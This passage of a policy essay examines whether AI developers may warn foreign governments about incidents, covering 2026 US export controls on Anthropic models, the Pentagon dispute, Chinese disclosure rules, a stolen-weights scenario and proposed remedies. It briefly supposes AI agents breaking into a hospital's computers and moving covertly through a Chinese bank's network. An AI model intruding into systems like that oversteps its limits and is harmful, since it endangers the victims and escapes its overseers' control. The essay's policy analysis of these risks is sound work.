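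- **30 June:** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which names Mythos as well as Fable.
- **1 July:** Fable returned to users worldwide. Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to widen Mythos access for its international partners.
- **10 September:** The European Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5, as Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

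Since 30 June, no one has needed a licence under the June order to use Mythos. Anthropic never offered it to the general public, and at least one foreign agency waited ten more weeks for access. The Commerce Department can restrict access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### Governments that relied on the models

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU had negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June, and it lost the offer within days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that cyber defenders in partner countries lost access too. The EU could still use a cybersecurity model from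 OpenAI.

Lutnick's letter restricted the models. It did not forbid Anthropic from warning anyone about an incident, but it would have made a warning harder to prepare. If Mythos had broken into a hospital's computers in Lyon on 14 June, Anthropic's foreign engineers could not have run the model to find out how. A British security officer at the company might also have asked a lawyer whether describing the model's behaviour to the French government required a licence.

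Foreign governments may also be losing their independent knowledge of the models. Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, though it gave American organisations access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials suspected that the company was aligning itself with the Trump administration. Anthropic has not explained its decision, and the institute tested a new OpenAI model at about the same time, so this may have been an isolated case. If such exclusions become routine, Britain will find it harder to check a warning from either the company or Washington.

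The EU has more leverage. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would use its enforcement powers, if needed, to get access to Mythos. Those powers took effect in August.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The export order came during another dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude in military work.

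The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled one of them unlawful. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

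Over the same summer, Anthropic was telling the National Security Agency about weaknesses in encryption, and its engineers were reportedly helping the agency use Mythos. The government therefore relied on information from a company that its military officially distrusted. There is no public evidence that officials ignored a warning because of the dispute. But an executive at Anthropic might now wonder whether the Pentagon would use a frank incident report against the company in court. A foreign ministry could also reasonably ask why it should trust information from a firm that the Pentagon calls a risk.

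### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

China has punished a company for telling its government about a software flaw too late. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other software does. Companies had built Log4j into a vast number of products, and an attacker could take over a machine by getting Log4j to record a single line of text.

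The engineer reported the flaw to the people who could repair the program, as security researchers normally do. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology learned of it from another organisation on 9 December, when it was already becoming public. Two weeks later, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from its partnership to share information on cyber threats. The company accepted the criticism and said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was.

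The ministry complained that Alibaba Cloud had not promptly reported the Log4j flaw to it. It did not object to the company's email to Apache, which Chinese rules allow. Under regulations in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the ministry within 48 hours. Log4j belonged to Apache, but Alibaba Cloud used it in its services, so it was unclear whether the deadline applied. The punishment was mild, but it showed Chinese companies that they should also report such flaws promptly to the government.

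For a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, the freedom to warn a foreign state depends on what the warning contains. The ban on telling foreign governments about unpublished flaws in other companies' software probably does not cover a plain message that a model has broken into a hospital. Other rules apply to Moonshot's own flaws and records:

- **A flaw in Moonshot's own product:** besides reporting it to the ministry, Moonshot must tell affected users about the risk and the repair if they need to install an update. A foreign government that used the product could learn of the flaw as a customer.
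- **The logs:** China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. If the FBI asked Moonshot for its records, the company would have to ask Beijing first.

A short warning may therefore be lawful when a full explanation is not. Still, few Chinese executives would send even that to Washington without asking their government first. Western security experts also worry that, under the 48-hour rule, Chinese intelligence agencies could exploit a reported flaw before anyone repairs it. Foreign companies might then hesitate to share details with a Chinese developer.

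### What Washington can forbid

The government can issue an export order quickly, and deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted these controls from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court. But the controls cover goods, software and technology, and a list of stolen passwords and the time of a break-in would be hard to describe as any of these. Even if the controls did cover such information, the exception for responding to cyber incidents would often apply.

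Under the president's order on classified information, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they may not do so merely to avoid embarrassment. A developer's own logs do not qualify unless it made them for the government. But if an intelligence officer told the company who was behind an attack, employees who passed that on could go to prison. A company would be wise to write down what it knows before accepting a secret briefing.

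Secrecy orders under patent law cover inventions in patent applications, so they would rarely affect an incident report. Information about nuclear weapon design can be secret even when a private person produces it, so if a model gave a user a workable bomb design, the developer could not include the design in a warning. The FBI can also demand certain customer records from a communications company and forbid it to mention the demand. That company could still tell a ministry that an AI agent was in the ministry's server.

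Emergency powers are limited too. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president can block many dealings with foreigners, but Harvard Law Review notes that the law protects "informational materials". It also protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value. The Defense Production Act, which officials considered using against Anthropic during the contract dispute, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work. Because it is a way to make a company do something, it would be an odd way to silence one.

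Washington can legally stop a model more easily than it can stop a company's warning, but in practice it may only need to ask. Some laboratories working on encryption suspended that work at the National Security Agency's request, with no published order forcing them to. According to Chatham House, a presidential directive on 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company that wants to keep its contracts may therefore comply with a request even if no court would enforce it.

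### What a company and its employees can do

In June, Anthropic complied while objecting in public. This worked because the dispute was about access and customers could wait. The same approach would work badly if an AI agent were still inside someone's network.

A lawsuit is usually slow, and the affected state may need its warning the same night. Judge Lin issued her August ruling about six months after the Pentagon's designation. Judges can suspend an order within days, but they hesitate when officials say national security is at stake.

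Publishing is quicker, and the American Constitution makes it hard for the government to prevent. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. An incident notice without dangerous technical details looks more like the first case. But a public notice is a clumsy way to reach one ministry, and it would also alert the attackers.

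A company could also warn a foreign government through its subsidiary in that country. An employee in Dublin, for example, could easily call the Irish authorities, who may have a right to the information. But the American parent would first have to send the facts to Dublin, and if they counted as controlled technology, sending them would already be an export. The US government could also punish the parent for what its subsidiary did.

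Europe has more power over the representative that foreign developers must appoint there. If that representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the AI Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The representative might therefore report a developer that stayed silent to please Washington.

Employees have less protection if they take their information abroad. California's whistleblower rules do not cover a call to a foreign embassy. A federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation, but it does not cover such a call either. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act to European authorities. Those rules would help an engineer in Paris, but an engineer in San Francisco who lost a job for making such a report would find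 it hard to enforce them against an American employer.

### Stolen weights and thirty days of silence

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an American developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best public model. The FBI believes the thieves do not know the theft has been discovered. The US government asks the company to tell nobody for 30 days. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and its shares trade in New York.

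| Duty | Deadline | Does Washington's request suspend it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: report the theft to the AI Office | Saturday 6 March | No |
| EU AI Act: report a serious incident | "Without undue delay", once the theft leads to serious harm | No |
| US securities rules: tell investors about a major cyber incident | Friday 5 March, if the company decides on Monday that the theft matters to investors | Only if the Attorney General finds a substantial risk to national security or public safety |
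| California and New York AI laws | No report unless someone is hurt | Nothing to suspend |

US securities rules contain almost exactly the exemption that the US government needs. The Attorney General can delay the announcement for up to 30 days and extend the delay if the danger continues. European law has no equivalent for a request from a foreign government. The AI Act leaves national security to the EU's member states, which protects French or Polish security decisions but not American ones.

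The conflict is less severe than it appears in the table. The Code is voluntary, and the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. If nobody has used the stolen copy yet, the company could argue that the Act does not require a report. It would still be breaking its promise under the Code, which it relies on to show regulators that it follows the law. And if the thieves used the model to shut down a German hospital on 10 March, the company would have to explain why it had said nothing for nine days.

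The company would do better to tell Washington on Tuesday that it will send Brussels a short, confidential report on Saturday. The report would name the model, give the date of the discovery and mention the ongoing police investigation. The AI Office has to keep such information confidential, and American officials would have four days to ask the Commission to restrict it to a few people. Washington could fairly object that a secret known in Brussels may spread to 27 national governments. But the company has made a commitment to the AI Office, and Washington has so far only made a request.

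If Washington replaced the request with a formal order, the company would have to choose between obeying it and complying with the EU's AI Act. It would probably obey the order, because its executives live in the United States and could go to prison. It would then face a fine under the Act of up to 3% of its turnover. It could cite the American order to ask for a smaller fine, but the Act does not guarantee a reduction.

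Countries outside the EU have no deadline to invoke, so they would face the same thieves for a month without knowing it. The FBI's argument for silence is strongest in the first days, when it may still recover the weights, and weakens as the thieves make more copies. Once the thieves attack an identifiable victim, the company should probably tell that victim the same day.

### A government that wants to tell a rival more

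Suppose that agents running on an unreleased American model are moving through the network of a Chinese bank. Washington wants to tell Beijing how to find them. The agents leave notes for each other in an unusual format, and the model's developer objects that describing this format would show Moonshot how the developer trains agents to work together.

Officials first have to get the description from the developer, which no federal AI law requires it to provide. The company's position is therefore strongest before it has told anyone. Afterwards, the Trade Secrets Act still forbids federal employees to reveal a company's secrets unless the law authorises them to. Employees who break this rule can lose their jobs and spend up to a year in prison, so an official on night duty would want a lawyer's opinion before calling Beijing. A regulation written in advance could authorise the disclosure.

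The company might also be entitled to compensation. In a 1984 case about the chemical company Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay if it reveals trade secrets after promising to protect them. This suggests that in a real emergency officials could sensibly send the warning first and settle compensation later, because money can make up for the developer's lost advantage over Moonshot but cannot undo a bank failure.

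The two sides could often avoid the argument. The bank's technicians mainly need the addresses, accounts and file names involved, few of which would help a competitor. If the technicians also needed to recognise the agents' notes, the developer could give them one example without explaining why the agents write that way. The larger danger is that a developer will tell CAISI less in its first report if it expects officials to pass everything on. CAISI could reduce that risk by letting companies mark which facts another state needs for its safety and which describe the model's design.

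### Three proposed remedies

Governments and companies could agree on disclosure rules before an incident. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft something similar for jailbreaks. Their scale would rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. The Fable jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure, since older models could do the same thing.

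A low score might not have stopped Lutnick, because his stated concern was foreign military intelligence, which the scale does not measure. But with an agreed scale, officials would have had to explain why a low score did not settle the matter. Foreign governments can also rely on such rules only if they are public. The Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for frontier models in August and did not publish it. For stolen weights, Washington and Brussels could copy the securities rule and allow a short delay in disclosure when a named official confirms the need in writing, as long as the AI Office is told of the delay in confidence.

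A default right to send a minimal safety warning would be more useful during an emergency. A developer could tell an affected state which of its systems are in danger, what to change and whom to call, unless a senior official in the home government forbade it in a written order, which would expire after a fixed time. The developer would not have to wait for officials to respond before sending the warning.

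A right to warn would work well for the Chinese bank because the message would contain no trade secrets. It would help less with stolen weights, because every country is a possible victim until the thieves choose a target, and a warning to all of them would soon reach the thieves. The right should therefore begin when the company can identify someone in danger. It would not have helped Australia in August 2026, when OpenAI was apparently free to write to Services Australia but waited four weeks. The right helps only companies that want to use it, so governments would need to combine it with a duty to warn.

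Intelligence agencies would have a serious objection, because they might be watching the same foreign network and a company's warning could expose their operation. The written order exists for such cases, but officials might start issuing one whenever a warning looked awkward.

An independent arbiter could limit that. The United States already has a secret court that reviews requests for intelligence surveillance, sometimes at very short notice. A similar panel could hear the company and the government within hours. It might side with the government most of the time, as the surveillance court does, and Beijing would hardly consider American judges neutral. An international arbiter would look fairer, but it would need to see American intelligence, and Washington is very unlikely to share that with a new global body.

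The panel would be more useful for reviewing blocked warnings afterward. It could read each order within a week and publish how many warnings the government had stopped and for how long. This would be too late for a state that had needed its warning immediately, but officials might block fewer warnings if they knew a judge would soon read their reasons.
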